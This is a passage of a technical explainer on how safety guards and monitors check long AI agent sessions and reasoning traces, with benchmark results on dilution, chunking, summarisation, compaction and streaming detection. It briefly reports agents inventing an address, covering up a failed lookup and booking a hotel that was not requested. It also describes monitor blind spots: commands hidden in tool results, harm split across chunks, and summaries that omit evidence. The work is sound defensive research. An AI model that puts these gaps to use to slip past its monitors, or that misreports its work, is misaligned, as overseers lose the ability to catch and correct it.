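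The researchers built the collection from runs in which an agent had completed its task correctly. They used a program to alter one step in each run, for example by adding a password-like key to a call that didn't need it, or by hiding a command in a tool's result. The twelve types of alteration also included milder faults, such as an invented argument or an outdated tool. Each altered transcript stops at the changed step, so the guard has to decide there, as it would in a blocking check.

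The researchers suggest that accuracy rises because a longer run includes more of the agent's actions, which makes a step that doesn't fit easier for the guard to recognise. A transcript begins with definitions of all the available tools, which can be long and contain no information about the agent's conduct. In a short run, these definitions make up most of the input. The hypothesis is untested but plausible. In *LongGuard*, by contrast, the added text carries no information about the unsafe passage.

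The two results conflict less than they seem to. At four characters per token, 22,000 characters is about 5,500 tokens, an eighth the length of the longest texts in *LongGuard*. The unsafe step in *TraceSafe* is always close to the end, where detection is often easier. The long and short transcripts also come from different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate length. Longer tasks may have places where alterations are easier to spot.

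Accuracy is also low to begin with. When asked only for "safe" or "unsafe", the models and guards scored between 46% and 63% on accuracy averaged equally across safe and unsafe transcripts, where guessing would score 50%. Most general-purpose models flagged nearly everything, while guards such as Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing. More specific instructions helped some models a lot. Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged 86% of the harmless transcripts in the simple test, but only 16% when it had to choose between "benign" and four named kinds of risk. With those options, it detected 83% of the unsafe transcripts.

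Much of the difficulty seems to come from reading JSON, the notation of nested brackets, names and values that tool calls and their results usually use. Across models, scores in *TraceSafe* correlated at about 0.8 with performance on a separate test of checking text against structured data, and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. A longer context window lets a guard that reads JSON poorly take in more of it, but doesn't improve how well the guard reads it.

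*HINTBench*, the collection that includes the hotel examples, has longer runs, averaging 24 steps. Its failures happen without an attacker or malicious user, so there is often no offensive wording for a guard to recognise. Wang and colleagues tested six specialised guards, with their standard instructions, and a range of general-purpose models on 400 unsafe and 136 safe synthetic runs. The counts below are calculated from their published accuracy and other scores.

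| Model | Unsafe runs flagged (of 400) | Safe runs flagged (of 136) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 350 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 342 | 55 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 383 | 126 |
| AgentDoG-Llama-8B | 366 | 117 |
| ShieldAgent | 322 | 101 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 42 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 5 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 1 | 0 |

The three guards made for chat labelled nearly every run safe, while the three made for agents flagged most of the safe runs along with the unsafe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones but still wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe runs.

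Length is probably not the main reason the chat guards failed here. Llama Guard 3 caught 66% of the unsafe items in *LongGuard*'s shortest texts, which were openly harmful, but only about 11% of the unsafe runs in *HINTBench*. *HINTBench* has no short versions of the same runs to confirm this.

A model that correctly flags a long run as unsafe may not find the step that made it unsafe, and whoever reviews the alert needs to know that step. Wang and colleagues scored models on this by combining the share of risky steps they found with the share of the steps they named that were risky, accepting answers within three steps of the right one. The best model scored about 59 out of 100, and human evaluators scored about 90. More reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly better at detecting unsafe runs with no extended reasoning than with the largest reasoning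 budget they allowed.

The same collection includes a more direct comparison of complete and partial transcripts. Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe run just after its first risky action and asked the models to judge the shortened version. The models missed many more unsafe runs, even though they had less text to read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 350 of the 400 complete runs but only 161 of the shortened ones, while GPT-5.5 went from 342 to 180. Sonnet also raised fewer false alarms, on 26 of 400 partial safe runs, so part of its drop came from answering "safe" more often.

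The removed steps contained useful evidence. An unsafe run in *HINTBench* has more than two risky steps on average, and the cut Wang and colleagues made leaves only the first. It also removes the consequences, such as a closing report that contradicts an earlier tool result. A blocking check has to decide at the same point, before the later steps have happened, so a longer context window can't include them.

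## What is gained and lost by splitting or condensing a session?

An operator who can't rely on a longer context window can split the session into chunks or condense it. Chunking keeps all the text and makes the dangerous part a larger share of what the guard reads at once, but it separates steps that may look dangerous only together. Condensing can keep those steps together, but it usually discards text, and the operator has to decide what to discard.

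### How chunking works

In chunking, software cuts a long text into pieces, sends each piece to the guard with the same instructions, and combines the verdicts into one. The operator chooses the chunk width, W, in tokens. If the chunks don't overlap, a text of L tokens produces L/W chunks, rounded up, so a 60,000-token session produces 118 chunks when W is 512.

A chunk boundary can split the passage that matters. At this width, a randomly placed 200-token passage has about a 39% chance of being split. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by at least 200 tokens ensures that one of them contains the whole passage, but requires more chunks. With an overlap of V tokens, the number of chunks is (L − V)/(W − V), rounded up, so an overlap of 256 tokens raises the count from 118 to 234. In an agent session, the software can also cut between steps, which keeps each tool call in one piece, although a long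 tool result may still need splitting.

The simplest rule for combining verdicts flags the session if the guard flags any chunk. Taking the highest score works the same way, except that the operator can adjust the threshold. Averaging the scores brings dilution back. If one chunk scores 0.95 and the other 117 score 0.02, the average is 0.028. A majority vote would flag the session only if the guard flagged at least 60 of the 118 chunks.

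Developers can easily choose the wrong rule by accident. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, part of the documentation for the transcript-scanning tool Inspect Scout, lists a default rule for each type of answer. Yes-or-no answers use the any-flag rule, numbers use the average, and labels use the most common one. So a developer who asks "Was this unsafe?" gets the any-flag rule, which is sensible, but if they ask the model to choose between the labels "safe" and "unsafe", they get a majority vote unless they change the setting.

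A detector that splits a session also needs a rule for answers it can't read. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a detector that can check segments in parallel and initially marks the whole input as malicious if any segment is. But if its software can't parse the model's answer for a segment, it records that segment as safe. The combined verdict doesn't show that a formatting error left the segment without a usable answer.

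The right segment size depends on why the operator is splitting the text. Inspect Scout makes segments that fill up to 80% of the scanning model's context window. For a 128,000-token window, that is about 102,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the longest texts in *LongGuard*'s dilution test. Segments of this size let a model process a very long transcript, but they do little to reduce dilution, which calls for much smaller segments.

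### LongGuard's remedies

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies for dilution that don't require retraining the guard. One of them, chunked detection, splits a text into non-overlapping chunks of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if the guard flags any chunk. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe). On texts of 32,768 words, chunking raised the average F1 of six guards from 40 to between 76 and 78, depending on chunk size. On texts of 256 words, which have little dilution to undo, it lowered the score by about a point.

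The other remedy, attention-head sharpening, changes the guard's internal computation instead of its input. In the experiment described earlier, the researchers increased attention on the unsafe passage directly, which required knowing where it was. Sharpening doesn't require this, because it uses the small set of attention heads that already give unsafe text more weight per token than filler.

An attention head computes a raw score s for each token and converts the scores into attention weights. Sharpening divides the scores by a temperature τ below 1 before the conversion:

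weight of token j = exp(s_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / τ)

Suppose one unsafe token has a score of 5 and 1,000 filler tokens have a score of 0. The unsafe token gets 13% of the attention at the usual temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles its score to 10 and raises its share to 96%. The effect in real guards was much smaller. The best setting for all but the shortest texts was a temperature of 0.5 on 10% of the attention heads, which raised the average F1 at the longest length from 40 to 56. The operator needs access to the model's internals to change the temperature, and most hosted guards don't provide it.

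Because the best setting varies with length, Chen and colleagues added a routing table to each remedy. For each guard, the table lists which setting, including doing nothing, gave the best F1 at each of the eight lengths, separately for prompts and responses. The guard first classifies the whole text as usual. If the answer is "unsafe", it stands. Otherwise, the software applies the setting listed for that length.

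They tested this on held-out texts from their own benchmark, two kinds of long attack prompts, and two sets of responses padded with Wikipedia text. The table shows the average gain over these five collections. Gains are in points of F1, except for the attack prompts, which include no safe texts and are scored by recall.

| Guard | Chunking with routing | Sharpening with routing |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | +40.0 | +26.8 |
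| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | +21.8 | +12.6 |

The average gains of about 22 and 13 points come mostly from guards that started with low scores. The two Nemotron guards started at around 40 points, while PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard started at 82 and 87 and had less room to improve. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain from chunking comes from one collection, the many-shot jailbreaks, where its recall rose from 11% to 100%. Its original failures there were mainly unreadable outputs.

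PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard still lost a lot of recall on the longest texts in the earlier results. Many of the test texts are much shorter, so an average gain near zero doesn't rule out a useful gain in long sessions. The gain also depends on the type of surrounding text. Chunking raised the six guards' average F1 from 68 to 80 when the filler was program code, and from 47 to 71 when it was chatbot conversations.

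Routing contributed little, since one fixed chunk setting gained about 20 of the 22 points. With routing, chunking processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single ordinary call for 256-word texts and 2.9 times as many for 32,768-word texts. Sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many. These figures include the ordinary first pass, and a text that the guard flags on that pass needs no second one.

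### False alarms and repeated instructions

Every extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent. It would clear all 118 chunks of a harmless 60,000-token session only about 55% of the time (0.995^118), so about 45% of such sessions would get at least one false flag. In the earlier example of 980 safe sessions and 20 unsafe ones, the guard would raise about 440 false alarms and at most 20 correct ones. To keep the false positive rate for whole sessions at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.04% of harmless chunks.

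Errors in a real session are probably not independent. A guard that wrongly flags a piece of security code as an attack is likely to do so each time the agent opens the file. False flags would then cluster in fewer sessions, and the share of sessions affected would be below 45%.

Chen and colleagues varied the chunk width on texts of 32,768 words to measure how false alarms build up. They averaged the results across the same six guards.

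| Chunk width | Number of chunks | Safe texts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 words | 64 | 34.9% | 77.5 |
| 256 words | 128 | 45.4% | 78.1 |
| 128 words | 256 | 57.7% | 77.4 |
| 64 words | 512 | 75.5% | 76.1 |

By comparison, the guards wrongly flagged 14% of safe 256-word texts when they read each one whole. The rise from 14% to 35% is about what independent errors would produce if the guards wrongly flagged 0.4% of the added chunks, a rate close to the one in the example above. Ordinary tool results may well cause more false alarms than the pre-screened Wikipedia filler.

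F1 barely changes down the table, although the false positive rate more than doubles. This is partly because 58% of the texts in the full benchmark are unsafe, which limits how far false alarms can lower precision. Where only 2% of sessions are unsafe, the narrowest chunks would be much worse than the widest. An operator should therefore choose the chunk width using a realistic mix of safe and unsafe sessions.

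Requiring two flagged chunks instead of one would cut the false-alarm rate in the 118-chunk example from 45% to 12%. But the guard would then miss a session with a single dangerous step, unless the chunks overlapped enough for that step to appear in two of them. The operator could instead have a stronger model recheck each flagged chunk.

The guard also needs its instructions with every chunk. If they take up 500 tokens, 118 copies add 59,000 tokens to the 60,000-token transcript, nearly doubling the text the guard reads. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, 15 copies add only 7,500, but longer chunks allow more dilution. Prompt caching can make the copies cheaper, because the instructions are identical and can come first each time. Running the checks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of text to read. With 16 guard calls at a time, 118 chunks take eight rounds.

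Chunking saves work in a live session because verdicts on earlier chunks remain valid. The guard needs to read only the new text at each step, whereas a guard that judges the whole transcript has to consider the earlier steps again.

### Harm that no single chunk contains

Under the any-flag rule, the guard can catch a session only if at least one chunk looks unsafe by itself. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file for a legitimate reason and, two hours later, emails a report to someone outside the company. Both actions may be permitted. The harm is that the report contains confidential material from the file, and a guard that receives the two steps in separate chunks can't compare them. A lower threshold would mostly flag more harmless emails. A better guard wouldn't solve the problem either, because neither chunk contains both the file and the report.

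*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three patterns of evidence in long sessions. Sparse evidence is a few telling passages among a lot of harmless text. Delayed evidence is an early cue whose importance becomes clear only from a later consequence. Compositional evidence consists of steps that are harmless separately but unsafe together. Chunking suits sparse evidence, the kind in *LongGuard*'s benchmark, so the 22-point gain doesn't show how well chunking handles the other two.

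Attaching the user's request to every chunk would restore one important comparison and add little to the cost of running the guard. In the hotel case, the guard could then check the booking against the request. This would not help with the invented address in Miami if the failed lookup and the closing report were in different chunks. More overlap between chunks would help only if it covered the whole distance between the two.

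Another option is to have a model combine the results. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes a setting in which a language model reads the answer and explanation for every segment and writes a single result. This model can connect distant steps, but only if the explanations include the relevant details. If the guard found nothing wrong with the segment that contained the failed lookup, its explanation may omit the lookup.

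Some sessions are split before any chunking. Coding agents often start sub-agents, each with its own conversation. By default, Inspect Scout's timeline mode scans these conversations separately and doesn't merge the results. If one sub-agent reads the confidential file and another sends the report, there may be no scan that covers both actions in full.

### Selecting messages and writing summaries

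The simplest way to condense a session is to leave out whole categories of message. Anthropic also had to make this choice for Claude Code's classifier. Inspect Scout can leave out system messages, reasoning, and tool calls with their results. By default it leaves out only system messages, but these often contain the operator's rules for the agent, so a scanner that checks for rule violations may need to include them.

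Tool results make up most of the text, so they are the obvious thing to cut. This needs no extra model call, and the remaining messages keep their exact wording. Cutting tool results also stops commands hidden in them from reaching the guard directly. But the guard can no longer detect those commands or check whether the agent reported the results truthfully. Cutting the agent's reasoning removes any plan stated there.

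A written summary can condense a session while keeping a little from every part of it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors Claude when it operates a computer. A model reduces each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens of text. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions so that a human reviewer can check the originals.

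The second stage can reveal harm that a check of a single session would miss. For example, a request to click a button on a website might be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the difference may become clear only over many interactions. The summaries also helped the system flag harms that Anthropic hadn't specifically listed in its instructions, such as attempts to buy explosive precursors.

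Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether harm had occurred. These are good results, but they don't show how much harmful activity the whole system misses. If 2% of summaries leave out something important, the problem is much worse if those summaries cover the harmful sessions than if they cover random ones. The text being summarised can also contain instructions aimed at the summariser. Sumers and colleagues did not publish their exact prompt, to make such attacks harder.

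A summary of a few hundred tokens works best for background review, where a person can go back to the full record. It is less suited to blocking checks because it may omit details the guard often needs to decide whether to allow an action, such as the exact recipient of an email or the arguments of a command.

### TRACE

Hong and colleagues designed TRACE to connect evidence from distant steps without relying on a written summary. It condenses the transcript into a latent state, a small set of numerical vectors inside a model, in the following steps:

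1. The software converts the transcript into embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. The transcript can have up to 32,000 tokens.
2. It adds 16 vectors to the end, called query tokens, whose values the system learns during training.
3. A language model called the Compressor processes the whole sequence. Because the query tokens come last, each of them can draw on information from any part of the transcript.
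4. The Compressor's outputs at those 16 positions form the latent state.
5. A second language model, the Reader, receives the original transcript followed by the latent state. A final layer converts its last output into a probability that the session is unsafe.

The Compressor and Reader start as copies of the same model. Training adjusts only the query tokens, the Reader's final layer and small add-on modules in the Compressor. It minimises the binary cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability that a transcript is unsafe and y is 1 for an unsafe transcript and 0 for a safe one. Individual steps have no labels, so the system has to learn from the overall verdict which parts of a transcript matter.

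Hong and colleagues kept the full transcript in the Reader's input because the latent state loses detail, so TRACE doesn't shorten what the guard has to read. The system therefore processes the text twice, and a 60,000-token session exceeds its limit. In their timing test, TRACE took 183 milliseconds per transcript and 31.9 GB of memory, compared with 155 milliseconds and 15.4 GB for an ordinary fine-tuned guard, so its benefit has to come from better detection.

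The table gives percent accuracy for versions built on Qwen3-8B. MAGE is a guard that keeps a written memory of up to 512 tokens and updates it as the session proceeds.

| Test | TRACE | Ordinary fine-tuning | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench (records of agent interactions) | 91.6 | 80.2 | 83.1 |
| Pre-Ex-Bench (plans before execution) | 92.1 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| R-Judge (short agent records) | 93.4 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
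| LongSafety sample, sparse evidence | 70.1 | 57.2 | 61.3 |
| LongSafety sample, delayed evidence | 71.2 | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| LongSafety sample, compositional evidence | 69.5 | 51.5 | 49.6 |

For the last three rows, annotators sorted cases from LongSafety, a collection of long-context safety tests, by the pattern of evidence. TRACE's lead over MAGE is about 9 points for sparse evidence and about 20 for the other two patterns. This supports the argument for compressing the whole transcript at once, rather than selecting what to keep before it is clear which early details will matter, as MAGE does. TRACE still caught only 61% to 63% of the unsafe cases in these groups.

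Hong and colleagues also tested the effect of length by splitting 200 long texts into paragraphs, ranking the paragraphs by their relevance to the safety issue, and building progressively longer versions with the most relevant paragraphs first. As the texts grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's score fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. This is good evidence that TRACE resists dilution, at least up to that length. But the most relevant paragraphs were always together at the start, so the test didn't require connecting distant passages. And 8,000 words is about 11,000 tokens, less than a tenth of what the agent read at the median step in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions.

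The researchers tested whether the latent state contains information about the particular transcript by swapping in the latent state of another transcript with a similar length and the same label. Accuracy on Pre-Ex-Bench fell from 92% to 82%. The swap should have made little difference if the latent state had encoded only a verdict. Removing the latent state cut accuracy on R-Judge from 93% to 48%, but that result is harder to interpret because nearly everything the system learned is in the Compressor.

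TRACE also misjudged some cases of the kind it was built for. In one, a user asked an agent to read an email that contained an instruction to send the user's flight details to another address. The agent sent them, and TRACE missed it. In another, the agent only read a malicious program and correctly described it as malicious, but TRACE flagged the session as unsafe. A reviewer can't find the reason for these errors by looking at the 16 vectors, but could at least compare a written summary with the transcript.

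The next table applies the methods to three earlier cases. The entries follow from what each method removes, not from a test, and a guard can still miss evidence it receives.

| What the guard receives | Unwanted hotel booking | Invented Miami address | Command hidden in a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks | No evidence if the request is in another chunk | No evidence if the failed lookup is in another chunk | Command present |
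| User messages and tool calls only | Request and booking present | Failed lookup missing | Command missing, but any tool call it causes is present |
| Written summary | Depends on whether it says the user only wanted a comparison | Depends on whether it mentions the failed lookup | Depends on whether it mentions the command |
| Full transcript with TRACE's latent state | All evidence present | All evidence present | All evidence present |

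### What the agent's own compaction leaves for the guard

An agent's software may condense the session before the guard receives it. This compaction is meant to help the agent continue its task, so it tends to keep what the agent will need next, which may not include evidence of what went wrong. *Compaction*, documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes a default prompt for summaries that include an overview of the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context worth preserving. Such a summary could easily omit a failed lookup that the agent covered up.

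Inspect can also compact a session without a summary. One method clears older reasoning and then older tool results, but by default keeps the tool calls and the three most recent results. Another drops the oldest messages and keeps 80% of the conversation. Both keep the initial input messages, so a guard would still have the original request but could lose a restriction the user added halfway through.

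Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how Claude writes a summary to replace the older part of a conversation. Developers can keep recent turns word for word. If Claude is also the agent, a guard that reads the summary depends on the agent's own account of what it did. For example, if the agent misunderstood "compare these hotels" as "find and book a hotel", the summary may repeat the mistake, and a guard that reads only the summary will find that the booking matches the request. A summary can also obscure where an instruction came from, so that a command from a web page looks like part of the user's task.

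With some services, the guard can't read the compacted part at all. OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that carries earlier context forward for the model but isn't meant for people to interpret. Developers using automatic compaction may drop everything before that item to keep requests small. Older OpenAI documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, describes a version that kept all user messages word for word and encrypted the agent's messages, tool calls and results. A guard that received only this version could read the user's requests but not what the agent had done.

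An operator can avoid these losses by keeping a separate copy of the full session. Inspect already does this, since its compaction changes only what the model reads, not the stored history. The guard then has all the original evidence, but the full text may be several times longer than its context window. By default, Inspect Scout rejoins the messages from before and after each compaction and splits them into segments if necessary. The operator can instead have it scan only the part after the last compaction, which is cheaper but may leave out hours of the agent's work.

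## How can long reasoning be checked as it is written?

A guard can check an agent's transcript between steps, but a reasoning trace has no such breaks because the model writes it as one continuous output before it answers or calls a tool. At 50 tokens a second, a 10,000-token trace takes more than three minutes to write. The guard has to either wait until the trace is finished to give a verdict or judge incomplete reasoning.

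Long reasoning is hard to check as it is written because reasoning models try out ideas and drop them. A model may consider an unauthorised side task, then decide it has nothing to do with the user's request. Whether this is a problem depends on who reads the trace. If users can see it, harmful instructions in the trace reach them even when the final answer is a refusal. A hidden trace matters mainly as evidence of what the model will do next, so a rejected idea is reassuring.

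Guards differ on what they flag in a reasoning trace. *ReasoningShield* (2025) labels a trace harmful if it gives usable instructions at any point, whatever the conclusion. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a behaviour only if it shapes the model's reasoning or actions, so a model that notices a side task and declines it passes.

Guards made for chat do badly on reasoning. *ReasoningShield* compared 800 answers with 800 traces from four commercial reasoning models. On output from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WildGuard's F1 fell from 54% on answers to 21% on traces, and Llama Guard 4's fell from 45% to 23%. Half of the Claude traces had 182 tokens or fewer, so length can't explain the drop. The paper reports that Claude often presented harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping details that someone could misuse. A longer context window would not fix errors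 caused by this framing.

### Waiting for the end

The simplest method is to classify the finished trace, as *ReasoningShield* does. Its two guards, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, were trained on 7,000 traces. They write a step-by-step analysis and then label the trace "safe", "potentially harmful" or "harmful". The larger guard reached an F1 of 91.8% on traces from open models and 81.4% on traces from commercial models, which were not in its training data. Llama Guard 4 scored 56.2% and 33.7% on the same two sets.

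The guard still reached an F1 of 89.7% on traces that the researchers had lengthened to about 10,000 tokens. Its analysis can also help a reviewer find the problem. People checked the analysis for 120 risky traces and confirmed that it pointed to real evidence in 89% of them.

Instead of training a new guard, developers can split the trace and run an existing guard on each piece. When researchers cut 200 traces into 100-token windows and flagged a trace if any window looked harmful, WildGuard's F1 rose from 64% to 85%. *ReasoningShield* scored 92.5% on the same traces, probably in part because it could connect an early intention with a later detail.

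The 3-billion-parameter guard needed 5.8 seconds per trace because it writes an analysis, compared with 0.2 seconds for Llama Guard 3. Faster serving software would reduce the guard's time. For a 10,000-token trace, however, most of the delay comes from waiting 200 seconds for the main model to finish. If harmful text appears near the start, even an instant guard would flag it three minutes after it was written.

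### Rereading the text at intervals

An operator can shorten this delay by sending the unfinished trace to the guard at regular intervals. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes one such monitor, which runs alongside the main model and checks for faulty reasoning, such as contradictions. It treats each paragraph as a step. After each step, the monitor reads the original problem and all the steps so far, and it can stop the main model if it finds a fault.

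The longest delay before a flag, if the guard catches the harmful text at the first opportunity, is:

delay = k / v + g

Here k is the number of tokens between checks, v is the main model's writing speed in tokens per second, and g is the time the guard takes. Suppose the guard checks every 512 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. If a harmful sentence begins just after one check, the next check starts 512/50, or about 10, seconds later. The average delay is about 5 seconds, because harmful text can begin anywhere in the interval.

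Checking more often shortens the wait before new reasoning is checked, but increases the total amount of text the guard must read. The table shows this trade-off for a 10,000-token trace, excluding the guard's own running time and instructions.

| Tokens between checks | Longest wait for a check | Number of checks | Total tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.6 seconds | 313 | 1,570,000 |
| 128 | 2.6 seconds | 79 | 404,000 |
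| 512 | 10.2 seconds | 20 | 107,000 |
| One check at the end | 200 seconds | 1 | 10,000 |

A faster model shortens the wait in seconds, but the same amount of text goes unchecked. At 200 tokens a second, a user receives 512 tokens in 2.6 seconds, which is enough text for a full set of instructions.

Caching can avoid much of the rereading if the guard's earlier computation stays available. It helps less when the guard writes an explanation before giving a label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that such a guard has to write a new explanation at every check. *ReasoningShield* takes 5.8 seconds to give one verdict. In that time, a model writing 50 tokens a second adds almost 300 tokens, so the guard can't keep up with a check every 128 tokens.

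Guards also make more errors on partial text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, attribute this to training most guards on complete outputs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, ran guards after every sentence of responses that included reasoning. The ordinary version of Qwen3Guard-8B wrongly flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. False alarms add up over many checks, as with chunking, and a sentence may look harmful until the next one explains it.

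Training on partial responses reduces the problem. Yu and colleagues trained a guard, SentGuard, on responses cut off at different sentences, with many of the cuts close to the point where a response becomes unsafe. It flagged 90% of unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 67% when trained only on complete responses.

### Scoring each new token

A streaming guard avoids rereading by keeping its computation for the earlier text and processing only what is new. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one called Qwen3Guard-Stream, which comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It works as follows:

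1. The guard reads the user's prompt and labels it. The operator's software can end the conversation there.
2. As the main model writes its response, the software passes each token to the guard. The guard computes a hidden state, h, a list of numbers that represents the new token in the context of everything before it.
3. A small classifier attached to the guard's last layer turns h into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". It computes x = LayerNorm(W₁h) and then p = softmax(W₂x). Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. A parallel output gives the type of harm.
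4. The software flags the response only when two tokens in a row are unsafe or controversial, so that a single stray score does not stop the model.

To train this classifier, the Qwen team needed to know where each harmful response first became harmful, but each example had only one label for the whole response. The team therefore located the point automatically. Several language models continued the response from each token, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard labelled the results. If at least 85% of the continuations from a token were unsafe or controversial, a larger model judged the text up to that token without considering what might follow. The first token that failed both tests marked the start of the harm, and every later token received the same label.

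The second test matters because a model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Without this test, the guard would learn to flag the harmless opening.

Scoring text before it is complete lowers accuracy only slightly on the standard tests. The table compares F1 scores for the ordinary guard, which reads the finished response, and the streaming guard. The reasoning test consists of hand-labelled traces and answers, and the average includes it.

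| Guard size | Ordinary, average of seven tests | Streaming, average of seven tests | Ordinary, reasoning test | Streaming, reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

These scores somewhat overstate how well both versions perform, because the Qwen team used whichever treatment of "controversial" worked better on each test. They also provide little evidence of performance on very long traces. In the dilution test by Chen and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard's recall fell from 85% at the shortest length to 18% at the longest.

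The Qwen team separately measured how quickly its guard, which scores every token, detects harm. Annotators marked the first sentence in which each response became unsafe or controversial. For 813 responses without reasoning, the guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence 86% of the time. For 569 responses with reasoning, it flagged the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. In the remaining third, it took longer or missed the harm. At 50 tokens a second, generating 128 tokens takes 2.6 seconds.

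The streaming guard's main advantage over frequent rereading is that it needs less computation. The Qwen team compared it with an ordinary guard, resubmitting the whole response so far to the ordinary guard every 32 tokens. The streaming guard's processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response, while the ordinary guard's grew much faster.

Neither guard can use text that the main model hasn't written yet. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that this makes streaming guards block sensitive but harmless text and miss some jailbreaks. A trace that begins by describing how a poison works may go on to give a treatment plan, but the guard has to decide before the plan is written. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a guard to estimate the risk of a response from its opening. That may give an earlier warning, but it also stops some responses before they contain anything harmful.

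A good score for early detection can hide this kind of guesswork. On responses with reasoning, Yu and colleagues found that SentGuard flagged 90% of the unsafe ones within two sentences, against 37% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. They counted sentences from the start of the response, so a flag in the second sentence counts as a success even if the harm begins in the fifth. SentGuard also had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test. On the separate WildGuard test, the gap was smaller, at 89% against 53%, with similar false positive rates of 4.5% and 4.0%.

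The risk of a false alarm can also build up over a long trace. The tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026) count a response as unsafe if a streaming guard triggers at any point, and an operator would normally do the same. If the chance of a false trigger were 1 in 100,000 at each token, and the errors were independent, the guard would still stop about 10% of harmless 10,000-token traces. Requiring two flagged tokens in a row helps less than it would if errors were independent, because neighbouring tokens have nearly the same context and their errors are likely to coincide.

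### Holding text back until it is checked

Flagging harmful text quickly doesn't help much if the user has already read it. The software can prevent this by holding new text in a buffer until the guard clears it. How long the user waits then depends on whether the main model pauses during each check.

Yu and colleagues simulated checking responses as they were written. The responses averaged 160 tokens and were split into 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, and the guard took 36 milliseconds to check each chunk. If the model paused for every check, the total delay was 576 milliseconds (16 × 36). If it wrote the next chunk while the guard checked the last one, only the final check added delay, so the total was 36 milliseconds. This held at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because each chunk took at least 62.5 milliseconds to write, longer than the guard needed to check it. At 320 tokens a second,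 the guard fell slightly behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

The user also waits longer for the first words, because the software has to collect and check a whole chunk before showing anything. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, this takes about a quarter of a second with 10-token chunks. With 512-token chunks, the screen would stay blank for more than 10 seconds, and the text would arrive in bursts about 10 seconds apart. The complete response would finish only slightly later than usual, but it would feel much slower.

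Checking causes less delay when the user can't see the reasoning. The guard can check the trace while the model writes it, and the software can hold back only the answer or tool call. The added wait is then the time it takes to check the last piece of the trace. That final check is essential because an agent that settles on a harmful action in the last few hundred tokens could otherwise carry it out before the next scheduled check.

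Retrying after a flag can add more delay. The Qwen team tested its 4-billion-parameter streaming guard in CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens, deletes the unsafe part when the guard flags it, and has the main model try again up to five times. On jailbreak prompts, with reasoning switched on, this raised the share of safe responses from 44% to 72%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. The user waited an average of 101 extra tokens, or about 2 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Ordinary requests should trigger fewer retries, so their average wait should be shorter.

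### Traces too long to read at once

OwlSight, which Yan and colleagues released in October 2026, is a monitor for much longer reasoning. It is built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B and was trained on traces of up to 263,903 tokens. The operator writes a prompt describing what to look for. This can be specific, such as whether a claim that "leading scientists" prefer answer B pushed the monitored model towards B, or general, such as whether the model gave in to outside pressure.

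During training, OwlSight processes at most 33,024 tokens at a time. If a trace and its instructions exceed this limit, the software splits the trace into windows that overlap by 6,144 tokens. Each window includes the task context and a description of what to look for, so the monitor can compare any part of the reasoning with the user's request, but it can't compare two parts that are too far apart to fit in the same window.

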